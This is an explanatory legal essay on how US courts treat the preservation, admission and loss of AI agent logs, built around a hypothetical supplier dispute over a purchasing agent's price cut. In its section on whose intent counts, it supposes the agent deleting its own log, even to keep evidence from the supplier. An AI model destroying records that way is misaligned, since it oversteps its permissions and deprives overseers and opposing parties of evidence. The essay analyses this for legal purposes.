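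Once a litigation hold begins, K&L Gates advises companies to turn on logging where necessary, and *Bunnell* suggests that a court could order it. Recording an agent's text costs so little that a company would struggle to argue that it is too burdensome, so leaving logging off during a dispute is an avoidable risk.

### Getting the log into evidence

To use a preserved log as evidence under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party must first authenticate it by giving the court enough reason to find that the log is what the party says it is. A system administrator could testify about how the harness writes the log, but since December 2017 a written certificate has usually been enough. Rule 902(13) allows a certificate for records generated by a system that produces accurate results, and Rule 902(14) allows one for copies of electronic data that someone has verified by a process such as comparing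 hashes. The certificate must come from a qualified person, and the other side must get reasonable notice and a fair chance to challenge it.

Suppose the IT department copies the bracket log on 25 March and finds that the copy has the same hash as the original. A Rule 902(14) certificate can then show that the copy used at trial matches the log as it stood on 25 March, but showing that nobody changed the log in the previous three weeks would require a checkpoint from the night of the price cut.

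The next obstacle is hearsay, the rule that generally keeps out a statement made outside court if a party offers it to prove that the statement is true. It applies differently to different parts of the log:

- **The agent's email to the supplier** is probably not hearsay if the question is whether it proposed a new price, because the words matter for their legal effect and not for their truth.
- **The manager's instruction** is admissible if the supplier offers it against the manufacturer, because a party can't use the hearsay rule to exclude its own statements.
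- **Automatic entries**, such as the time of a tool call, usually fall outside the rule because no person made a statement. A federal appeals court reached this conclusion in 2015 about a map marker that Google Earth had generated from coordinates.
- **A buyer's note approving the price** would need an exception if the manufacturer offered it to prove the approval.

The most useful hearsay exception is for business records. It covers a record made at about the time of the event by someone with knowledge, or from information that person supplied, if the company kept it in the regular course of business and regularly made such records. The other side can still keep the record out by showing that its source or the way it was prepared makes it untrustworthy. A log that the company keeps every day as part of its internal controls should qualify more easily than one it started for the lawsuit.

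It is less clear how courts will treat text that contains a claim generated by the model, such as "the market price for this bracket is $9.20". The model isn't a person with knowledge, so the business records exception fits badly, but if the text isn't hearsay, the hearsay rule provides no check on its reliability. The judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025 to deal with this kind of problem. Under the proposal, machine-generated output offered without an expert would have to meet the standard for expert testimony if the same opinion from a human witness would. The party offering it would need to show that it came from sufficient data and a reliable method, reliably applied.

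Rule 707 is not in force and, under the usual timetable, could not take effect before December 2027. It would probably make little difference to an entry that only shows the agent changed a price, but it could matter a great deal if the manufacturer offered the agent's analysis as proof that $9.20 was the market rate.

### A hold for the purchasing agent

The manufacturer's legal department should start the hold on 24 March, the day the supplier's letter arrives, and give the technical work to people outside the purchasing team.

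| Record | Who can save it | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider's copies of prompts and outputs | The model provider, at the company's request | Ask in writing for an export and a pause in deletion before 2 April; keep the reply |
| Open sessions and the agent's stored memory | Whoever runs the harness | Export them before anyone closes a session or resets the agent |
| Agent log for the bracket contract | IT department | Exempt it from deletion; make a copy and record its hash |
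| Agent instructions, tool definitions, permissions, model version and purchasing policy as of 3 March | IT department | Save them before the next update |
| Contract history, approval log, order book and email server | Administrators outside purchasing | Suspend deletion for this contract and the accounts involved |
| Messages held by the manager and the buyers, including on phones and in personal AI accounts | Those employees, with help from IT | Send a specific notice; collect copies |

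The first two rows are the most urgent because their contents may disappear soonest. If the provider stores nothing, the company should record that fact, the date it found out and its reasons for choosing zero data retention, in case prosecutors ask about them.

The agent can't be relied on to follow a notice to preserve records, so IT should remove any permission the agent has to delete or rewrite logs. If the agent keeps working on the bracket contract, the harness should record its full inputs and outputs from 24 March onward.

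The manufacturer can't place the provider's model itself under a legal hold. If the provider plans to withdraw the version that cut the price, the manufacturer should run any tests it wants before the withdrawal and save the results.

The notice to the manager and the buyers should name the contract, the agent and the dates, and ask them to keep every message with or about the agent. It should also tell them not to discuss the dispute with a chatbot, because those conversations could become evidence and a lawyer's involvement may not protect them. According to Kilpatrick, the court in the OpenAI litigation did not protect a spreadsheet of employees' prompts that an in-house lawyer had supposedly requested, because it contained no legal advice.

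To check the hold, IT could pick an entry from 3 March and look for it again after 2 April, and after 1 June if the log normally lasts 90 days. The entry should still be there with the same hash. The legal department should review the list of records whenever the company changes its provider or harness, because a migration can delete records that the hold had preserved.

The supplier sues in September. If the two companies settle the following spring, the legal department should first check whether another dispute, investigation or retention law covers any of the same records. It can then release the hold in writing, tell the provider that the company no longer needs the data, and resume routine deletion of records past their retention date.

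## What courts do when agent records are lost

Suppose the manufacturer's litigation hold fails because nobody exempts the bracket log from the usual 90-day deletion schedule. On 1 June, the software deletes the entries for the night of 3 March. The supplier sues in September and asks for those entries. In a federal court, the consequences depend mainly on Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whose current version took effect on 1 December 2015 (Grimm, 2015).

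The bracket claim might never reach a federal court. When companies from different states have a contract dispute, federal courts hear it only if more than $75,000 is at stake. State courts have their own rules on lost evidence, and some are harsher. New York's courts can allow an adverse inference when a party lost relevant evidence through negligence, and Delaware's Court of Chancery can do so when the party was reckless. The examples below assume the supplier also disputes enough other orders to sue in federal court.

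### The tests in Rule 37(e)

e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)* reproduces the rule and the notes of the committee that drafted it. A court can act on lost electronically stored information (ESI) only if four conditions hold:

1. **Duty.** The company should have preserved the information because it expected a lawsuit or was already in one. By 1 June the manufacturer had had the supplier's letter for more than two months.
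2. **Loss.** The information once existed and is now gone.
3. **No reasonable steps.** The loss happened because the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.
4. **No replacement.** The company can't restore the information, and the other side can't get it from another source.

The committee did not expect perfection under the third condition, and it told judges to consider a company's resources and its experience with lawsuits. A flood or the collapse of a cloud service may excuse a loss, unless the company knew of the risk and ignored it. A large manufacturer that forgot to switch off its deletion schedule would probably not be excused.

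The fourth condition is often not met, because other systems still have copies of the information. The email server has the message to the supplier, and the contract system has the old and new prices. But if the log held the only copy of the market prices that the agent read, that part cannot be replaced.

When all four conditions hold, the court's powers depend on what else it finds:

| Further finding | What the court may do |
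| --- | --- |
| The loss prejudiced the other side | Order measures no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice, such as excluding a piece of evidence or letting both sides tell the jury about the loss |
| The company intended to deprive the other side of the information's use in the lawsuit | Presume that the information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, dismiss the company's claim, or enter judgment against it by default |

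The rule doesn't specify who must prove prejudice, because the supplier can hardly prove what was in a log it never saw. A judge who found prejudice might stop the manufacturer from testifying that its agent had found a market price of $9.20, since the supplier can no longer check that figure. But the judge could not use this power to stop the manufacturer from defending the price cut at all. The committee warned against remedies for prejudice that eliminate a party's central claim or defence.

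A judge who finds intent does not also have to find prejudice, and may impose a lighter penalty. The federal appeals court in New York confirmed in 2025 that the severe sanctions require intent, although the other side only has to show that intent is more likely than not.

These limits apply only to electronic records. *Rule 37(e)*, an article in the journal *Judicature*, points out that judges keep their wider powers over physical evidence, including printouts of electronic files. If the purchasing manager shredded a printed copy of the agent's morning summary, a court might punish that more easily than deletion of the electronic original.

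### Why carelessness is not enough

Before 2015, federal courts disagreed about whether losing evidence through negligence could justify an adverse inference. In *Residential Funding v. DeGeorge* (2002), the appeals court in New York held that it could, because the careless party should bear the risk of what the lost evidence contained. Companies with cases in several courts had to plan for the strictest one, and the committee found that they were spending too much on keeping data.

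The committee rejected *Residential Funding* mainly because a careless loss is poor evidence of what the lost record contained. Suppose half of all disputed agent logs would hurt the company that holds them. If a scheduled program deletes logs regardless of their content, half of the deleted logs would have hurt the company and half would have helped it. Now suppose that employees read the logs first, and delete 80 per cent of the damaging ones and 5 per cent of the helpful ones. The share of deleted logs that were damaging is then

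(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 94%

An adverse inference would usually be right in the second case, but no better than a coin toss in the first.

*Rule 37(e)(2)(B) Intent to Deprive* (Allman, 2024) recounts that an earlier draft of the rule would have allowed the adverse inference where the loss was "willful or in bad faith" and caused substantial prejudice. The Sedona Conference, a legal research group, favoured a test of specific intent to deprive, and the final rule uses one. The difference could matter when agent records are lost. An engineer who deliberately clears old sessions to free up storage acts wilfully, but may never have heard of the supplier and so have no intent to deprive it of evidence.

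This reasoning concerns what a lost log probably contained. It does less to encourage companies to keep their logs carefully, because a company that would rather not produce its log has little to fear from losing it by accident. The committee relied on the milder measures to address this problem.

English judges have more discretion. Under *Malhotra v Dhawan* (1997), a judge who is unsure which side to believe may resolve the doubt against a party that deliberately destroyed evidence. If the judge has reached a clear view on the remaining evidence, the judge should follow that view.

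### Five ways to lose the bracket log

No US court appears to have ruled on the loss of an AI agent's log. In August 2026, Subject to Inquiry noted that courts did not seem to have considered what steps are reasonable to preserve AI records. Kilpatrick found that judges were applying the ordinary tests for electronically stored information to prompts and outputs. The table therefore applies those tests to five versions of the bracket dispute.

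| What happened | Likely result | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software deleted the log on 17 March under a 14-day schedule, a week before the supplier's letter | No sanction, because the company had no duty yet | The rule and the committee's notes |
| Software deleted the log on 1 June under a 90-day schedule | Measures to cure any prejudice; an adverse inference only if someone intended the loss | The rule, and rulings on emails and chats |
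| The company never switched on logging | Probably no sanction for the night of 3 March, because no log existed to lose | Inference from the rule's wording |
| The provider stored nothing under zero data retention | No harm if the company kept its own log; otherwise much the same as having no logging | Inference |
| The agent deleted its own log on 10 April | Measures to cure any prejudice; intent depends on what people knew and did | Inference |

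The first result might not change even if another law or the company's own policy required it to keep the log for years. The committee said judges may consider such duties, but that breaking one doesn't prove the company failed to preserve evidence for this lawsuit.

If the company keeps no logs, its position is weaker after 24 March, because it then has a duty to keep the text of any new sessions with the supplier and is letting that text disappear. The TorrentSpy ruling supports treating such text as electronically stored information (ESI), but the judge imposed no sanction for data lost before her order.

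Timing also matters for zero data retention. A company that chose it for privacy reasons a year before the supplier's letter has a good explanation. But if a company switches to it the day after the letter and keeps no log of its own, new evidence will not survive, and a judge might well infer intent. The manufacturer would struggle to blame the provider because, according to Subject to Inquiry, OpenAI has acknowledged that customers with zero data retention control what they keep.

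### The New York Times's lost logs

The closest thing to a ruling on AI logs concerns employees' conversations with a model. The New York Times built a tool called ChatExplorer that let its staff use OpenAI's models, and made it generally available two weeks before it sued OpenAI in December 2023. The newspaper then lost about five months of the logs because of an employee's mistake about a 90-day deletion setting. OpenAI and Microsoft asked for all the surviving logs, and OpenAI also wanted to question a Times representative for four hours about the loss.

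Wang (2025) refused both requests in *Opinion & Order re: NYT ChatExplorer Logs*. The magistrate judge held that how Times staff used OpenAI's models was irrelevant because the copyright dispute was about OpenAI's use of the newspaper's articles. Rule 37(e) did not apply to the loss of irrelevant logs. She added that the request would have been disproportionate anyway. Checking more than 80,000 entries for privileged material, at one minute each, would take about 1,333 hours and cost about $1 million at $750 an hour.

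Wang relied on an earlier decision requiring the complaining party to show that the lost material would have supported its case. This is stricter than the committee's notes, which let judges decide who must prove prejudice. The bracket supplier might struggle to meet the stricter standard for a log it had never seen, though the surviving email could help by showing what the agent had done.

The manufacturer could not use the ruling to excuse losing its own log, because that log recorded the event in dispute. A company that lost the log of an agent that only summarised meetings would have a better chance. The judge also called the Times's loss inadvertent, so OpenAI would have struggled to prove intent even if the logs had been relevant.

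### Google's disappearing chats

The cases about Google's internal chats are a better guide to how courts treat default settings. For years, Google's chat program deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned history on. After Epic Games, a video game company, sued Google over its app store in 2020, Google left the default in place and let employees under a legal hold decide which chats to save.

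In March 2023, Judge James Donato found that Google had not taken reasonable steps to preserve its chats and had intended to deprive its opponents of them. He ordered Google to pay its opponents' legal costs on the issue. At the trial that autumn, he told the jury it could infer that the deleted chats were unfavourable to Google, and the jury found for Epic. Nobody can tell how much the instruction contributed to the verdict.

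One court responded to this practice with an adverse inference. Two other federal judges considered it in the US government's antitrust cases against Google, over search in 2024 and advertising technology in 2025. Both criticised the company sharply but imposed no sanction, since they had found it liable on other evidence.

Donato did not treat the 24-hour default as proof of intent by itself. Google could have turned on chat history for everyone under the hold, and it had assured the court that it was preserving evidence but had not mentioned the chats. Some employees had also discussed keeping sensitive conversations off the record. The manufacturer would be in a similar position to Google if it knew the 90-day deletion was running, let the purchasing manager choose which agent sessions to export, and told the court it had kept everything. If it had merely overlooked one setting, its conduct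 would be closer to that of the Times.

### Losing records after a court order

Courts have broader powers when a party loses records in breach of an order. Under Rule 37(b), a judge can penalise a party for disobeying an order about evidence without finding that it intended to deprive the other side of that evidence. The judge can, for example, treat a disputed fact as proved.

The publishers suing OpenAI are asking the court to use this power. In their July 2026 motion, the News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI took no steps to comply with the May 2025 preservation order. They say that continued deletion removed about 5 per cent of the 20 million conversations chosen for the agreed sample, and that OpenAI replaced them with others. They also say that OpenAI first produced the sample with 19 billion redactions, which the judge called "unusable".

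The News Plaintiffs ask the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that ChatGPT's logs contain, or would have shown, substantial copying of their articles. They want the jury told of that finding and OpenAI ordered to pay their costs. As a fallback, they invoke Rule 37(e), which would require them to prove intent to get an adverse inference. They also rely on the court's inherent authority, although the committee wrote that the 2015 rule bars courts from using that authority as a basis for certain measures over lost electronically stored information.

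OpenAI accuses the publishers of using their July sanctions motion to "rewrite history" and seek an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). In March, the judge put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported. The July motion appears to be undecided. As of early November, the court had also not ruled on the main question of whether OpenAI's training was lawful, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

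If the bracket supplier worries that logs are disappearing, it has good reason to ask the court early for an order to preserve them. The order would also specify exactly what the manufacturer must keep.

### Whose intent counts when software deletes

Suppose the agent runs short of storage on 10 April and deletes old files, including the bracket log, without anyone at the manufacturer knowing. The severe sanctions under Rule 37(e) require that "the party" intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. The party here is the manufacturer, and a company forms an intention only through people.

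Agency law doesn't supply an intention here. It normally attributes to an employer what its employees do and know in the course of their work. But under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of US case law, a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense and counts as an instrument of the person using it. The deletion would then be the manufacturer's own act, as if it had set up a shredder badly, but there would be no employee's state of mind to attribute to the company.

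A court would probably look at the people around the agent instead:

- If nobody foresaw the deletion, the company may still have failed to take reasonable steps, since IT could have removed the agent's permission to delete logs. The supplier could get measures to cure prejudice, but no adverse inference.
- If the manager told the agent to "tidy up" the bracket files before the lawyers saw them, the manager's intent would probably count as the company's. The manager might reply that the aim was to hide a mistake from the boss, which is different from depriving the supplier of evidence.
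- If IT discovered the deletions on 11 April and let them continue, the supplier would have a good argument for intent, especially if IT knew about the lawsuit.

In its 2006 notes on the previous version of the rule, which e-Discovery Team also reproduces, the committee anticipated the third situation. It recognised that computers often overwrite information without the operator knowing, but said that a party may not let this continue in order to destroy evidence it must keep. The 2015 rule replaced the text those notes explained, but the reasoning still fits.

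The case would be harder if the agent's written reasoning included the words "delete these entries so that the supplier cannot use them". A court that treated the agent as an instrument could not attribute that purpose to the manufacturer without evidence that a person shared it. The text would still be a reason to find out what instructions the agent had received.

This leaves a gap, because a company could benefit when its agent conceals evidence, even if no employee intended it. A recklessness standard like Delaware's would narrow that gap. A company that had seen its agent delete inconvenient records, and still let it keep permission to delete them, would look reckless even if nobody wanted the evidence gone.

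*Airbnb v. Tillman*, the Kansas ruling on a Codex agent's access to confidential files, is only an analogy, because nobody had lost any evidence. Robinson quotes the judge as saying she could not accept "under any read of the English language" Tillman's claim that he had submitted nothing. Airbnb wanted Tillman banned from using AI for the whole case, but the judge did not do that or strike out the filings he had written with it.

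Her reasoning suggests that users are responsible for what they allow an agent to do with files, even if they don't do it themselves. A judge could similarly hold that a company that lets its agent delete logs has failed to protect them. But the issue in Kansas was whether Tillman had broken an order, not whether he had meant to harm Airbnb's case. The analogy therefore supports finding that the manufacturer failed to take reasonable steps, but does little to establish intent.

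### When deletion is a crime

Section 1519 of the US criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly destroy, alter, conceal or falsify a record with the intent to obstruct a federal investigation or another matter within a federal agency's authority. Congress enacted it as part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. The section applies even if the investigation has not begun, provided that the person had one in mind.

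Prosecutors could not use Section 1519 against Arthur Andersen because the firm's shredding came before the law. They charged it under an older law against corruptly persuading others to destroy documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the jury instructions allowed a conviction even if Andersen honestly believed its conduct was lawful, and did not require a link between the shredding and any particular official proceeding. Section 1519 makes that link much less of an obstacle, but prosecutors still have to prove intent.

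In *Yates v. United States* (2015), an inspector had found undersized red grouper on a fishing boat, and the captain, John Yates, had them thrown overboard before they could serve as evidence. Prosecutors argued that a fish was a "tangible object" under section 1519. Five of the nine justices disagreed, four of them because they read the phrase to cover only objects used to record or preserve information. An agent's log is a record under any of the justices' readings, and the server that holds it is an object used to preserve information.

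If the purchasing manager heard of a federal investigation and told the agent to erase the log, using an agent would be no defence. Changing the recorded price from $9.20 to $9.50 could also be a crime, because section 1519 covers false entries. If the agent deleted records without being told to, it could not be guilty of a crime, and prosecutors would need to find a person who knew about the deletion and wanted to obstruct the investigation.

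Section 1519 would probably not apply to the supplier's private claim, because the claim is not a federal agency matter. Section 1512(c) covers anyone who corruptly destroys a record to keep it out of an official proceeding, including a federal lawsuit. Neither section makes it a crime never to have kept a log.

### How often courts penalise lost evidence

Few federal civil lawsuits involve a motion for sanctions over lost or destroyed evidence, known as spoliation. Emery Lee of the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, examined 131,992 civil cases filed in 19 districts in 2007 and 2008. His 2011 study found such motions in 209 of them, or about one case in 630. At that rate, a company facing ten federal lawsuits a year would expect one such motion about every 63 years.

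The rate would probably be higher for the manufacturer. Lee's total includes many cases that ended before the parties exchanged any evidence, and a dispute about an agent's conduct depends heavily on digital records. The study also predates the current Rule 37(e) and the widespread use of workplace chat programs.

In 2010, the lawyer Dan Willoughby and two co-authors reported that courts had granted sanctions in 230 (57 per cent) of the 401 federal cases they found in which a party sought them over electronic evidence. The rate for all such motions was probably lower, because the study relied on written decisions, which judges are more likely to produce when the misconduct is serious or the dispute is close. Some of those sanctions were for negligence and might not be available now.

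Judges were also slow to adopt the 2015 rule. *Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017) counted about 100 district court opinions and four appellate opinions that applied or referred to the rule, and more than 60 decisions in which judges ignored it. A company could not then be sure that a judge would require proof of intent. The count is now nine years old and does not show how many motions succeeded.

These figures leave out the effect of lost records on settlements. If the manufacturer's lawyers discover in October that the log is gone, they may advise their client to pay the $40,000 before the supplier files a motion, and a study of sanctions would not count that loss.

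### The incentive to keep no log

A company may face sanctions for losing a log, but usually not for failing to create one. This arguably rewards companies for recording as little as possible.

How large the reward is depends on who wins when there is no log. Suppose a company's agents cause ten disputes a year over $40,000 each, and complete logs would prove the company right in six of them. With logs, it pays $160,000 for the other four. Without logs, it pays $120,000 if it loses three disputes out of ten, and $200,000 if it loses five. Leaving aside the small cost of storage, logging saves money only if

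share of disputes lost without logs > share in which the logs would prove the company wrong

The companies with the worst agents therefore have the least reason to log what those agents do. The research on SOX found a similar problem. Companies that had disclosed weak controls tended to fare worse after a restatement than those that had not.

A company has some reason to keep records because it may need them to defend itself. The bracket contract has a price of $10.00, so the manufacturer would normally have to prove that the supplier agreed to less, and without records it would probably lose. But the burden of proof often falls on someone outside the company. A job applicant who suspects that an agent rejected her because of her age has to show what the agent did, and the employer may be better off without the records she would need.

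Other laws fill part of this gap. Brokers must keep their communications, and California employers must keep the data from their hiring systems. Under the Justice Department's December memorandum, federal prosecutors may also think less of a company's compliance programme if the company can't account for what its AI did. None of this would help the bracket supplier in its private dispute.

A law could go further and presume that the facts are against a company that failed to keep a required record. Similar rules already exist. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), the US Supreme Court held that when an employer has not kept proper time records, employees can rely on a reasonable estimate of their hours, which the employer then has to disprove. In Germany, if a doctor fails to record an important and medically necessary treatment, the courts presume that the doctor did not give it.

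For agents, the equivalent would be for courts to presume that a buyer did not approve a price change unless the company can produce a record of the approval. In the example of ten disputes, a company without logs could then lose all ten and pay $400,000, so logging would save it money no matter how badly its agents behaved.

This presumption would be justified because the company could have made the record cheaply and the supplier could not have made it at all. It would not depend on the idea that missing logs are usually damaging, which the 2015 committee rejected for careless losses. The company should be able to rebut the presumption with other evidence, such as the buyer's testimony or an email, because otherwise a single outage could expose it to opportunistic claims. The presumption would also need to rest on a clear duty to make the record, because both existing versions apply only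 to records that the law required someone to make.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive has a weaker rule. For products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026, courts will presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. Defendants only have to disclose evidence at their disposal, so the rule can miss companies that never kept logs. The directive also compensates individuals for injury and damage, so it would not cover the bracket supplier's lost revenue.

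Even without a new law, the supplier's next contract could provide that a price change takes effect only if the manufacturer can produce a record, kept by someone outside the purchasing team, that a named buyer approved it. If the log disappeared for any reason, the price would stay at $10.00, and nobody would have to prove what an agent or its operators had intended.
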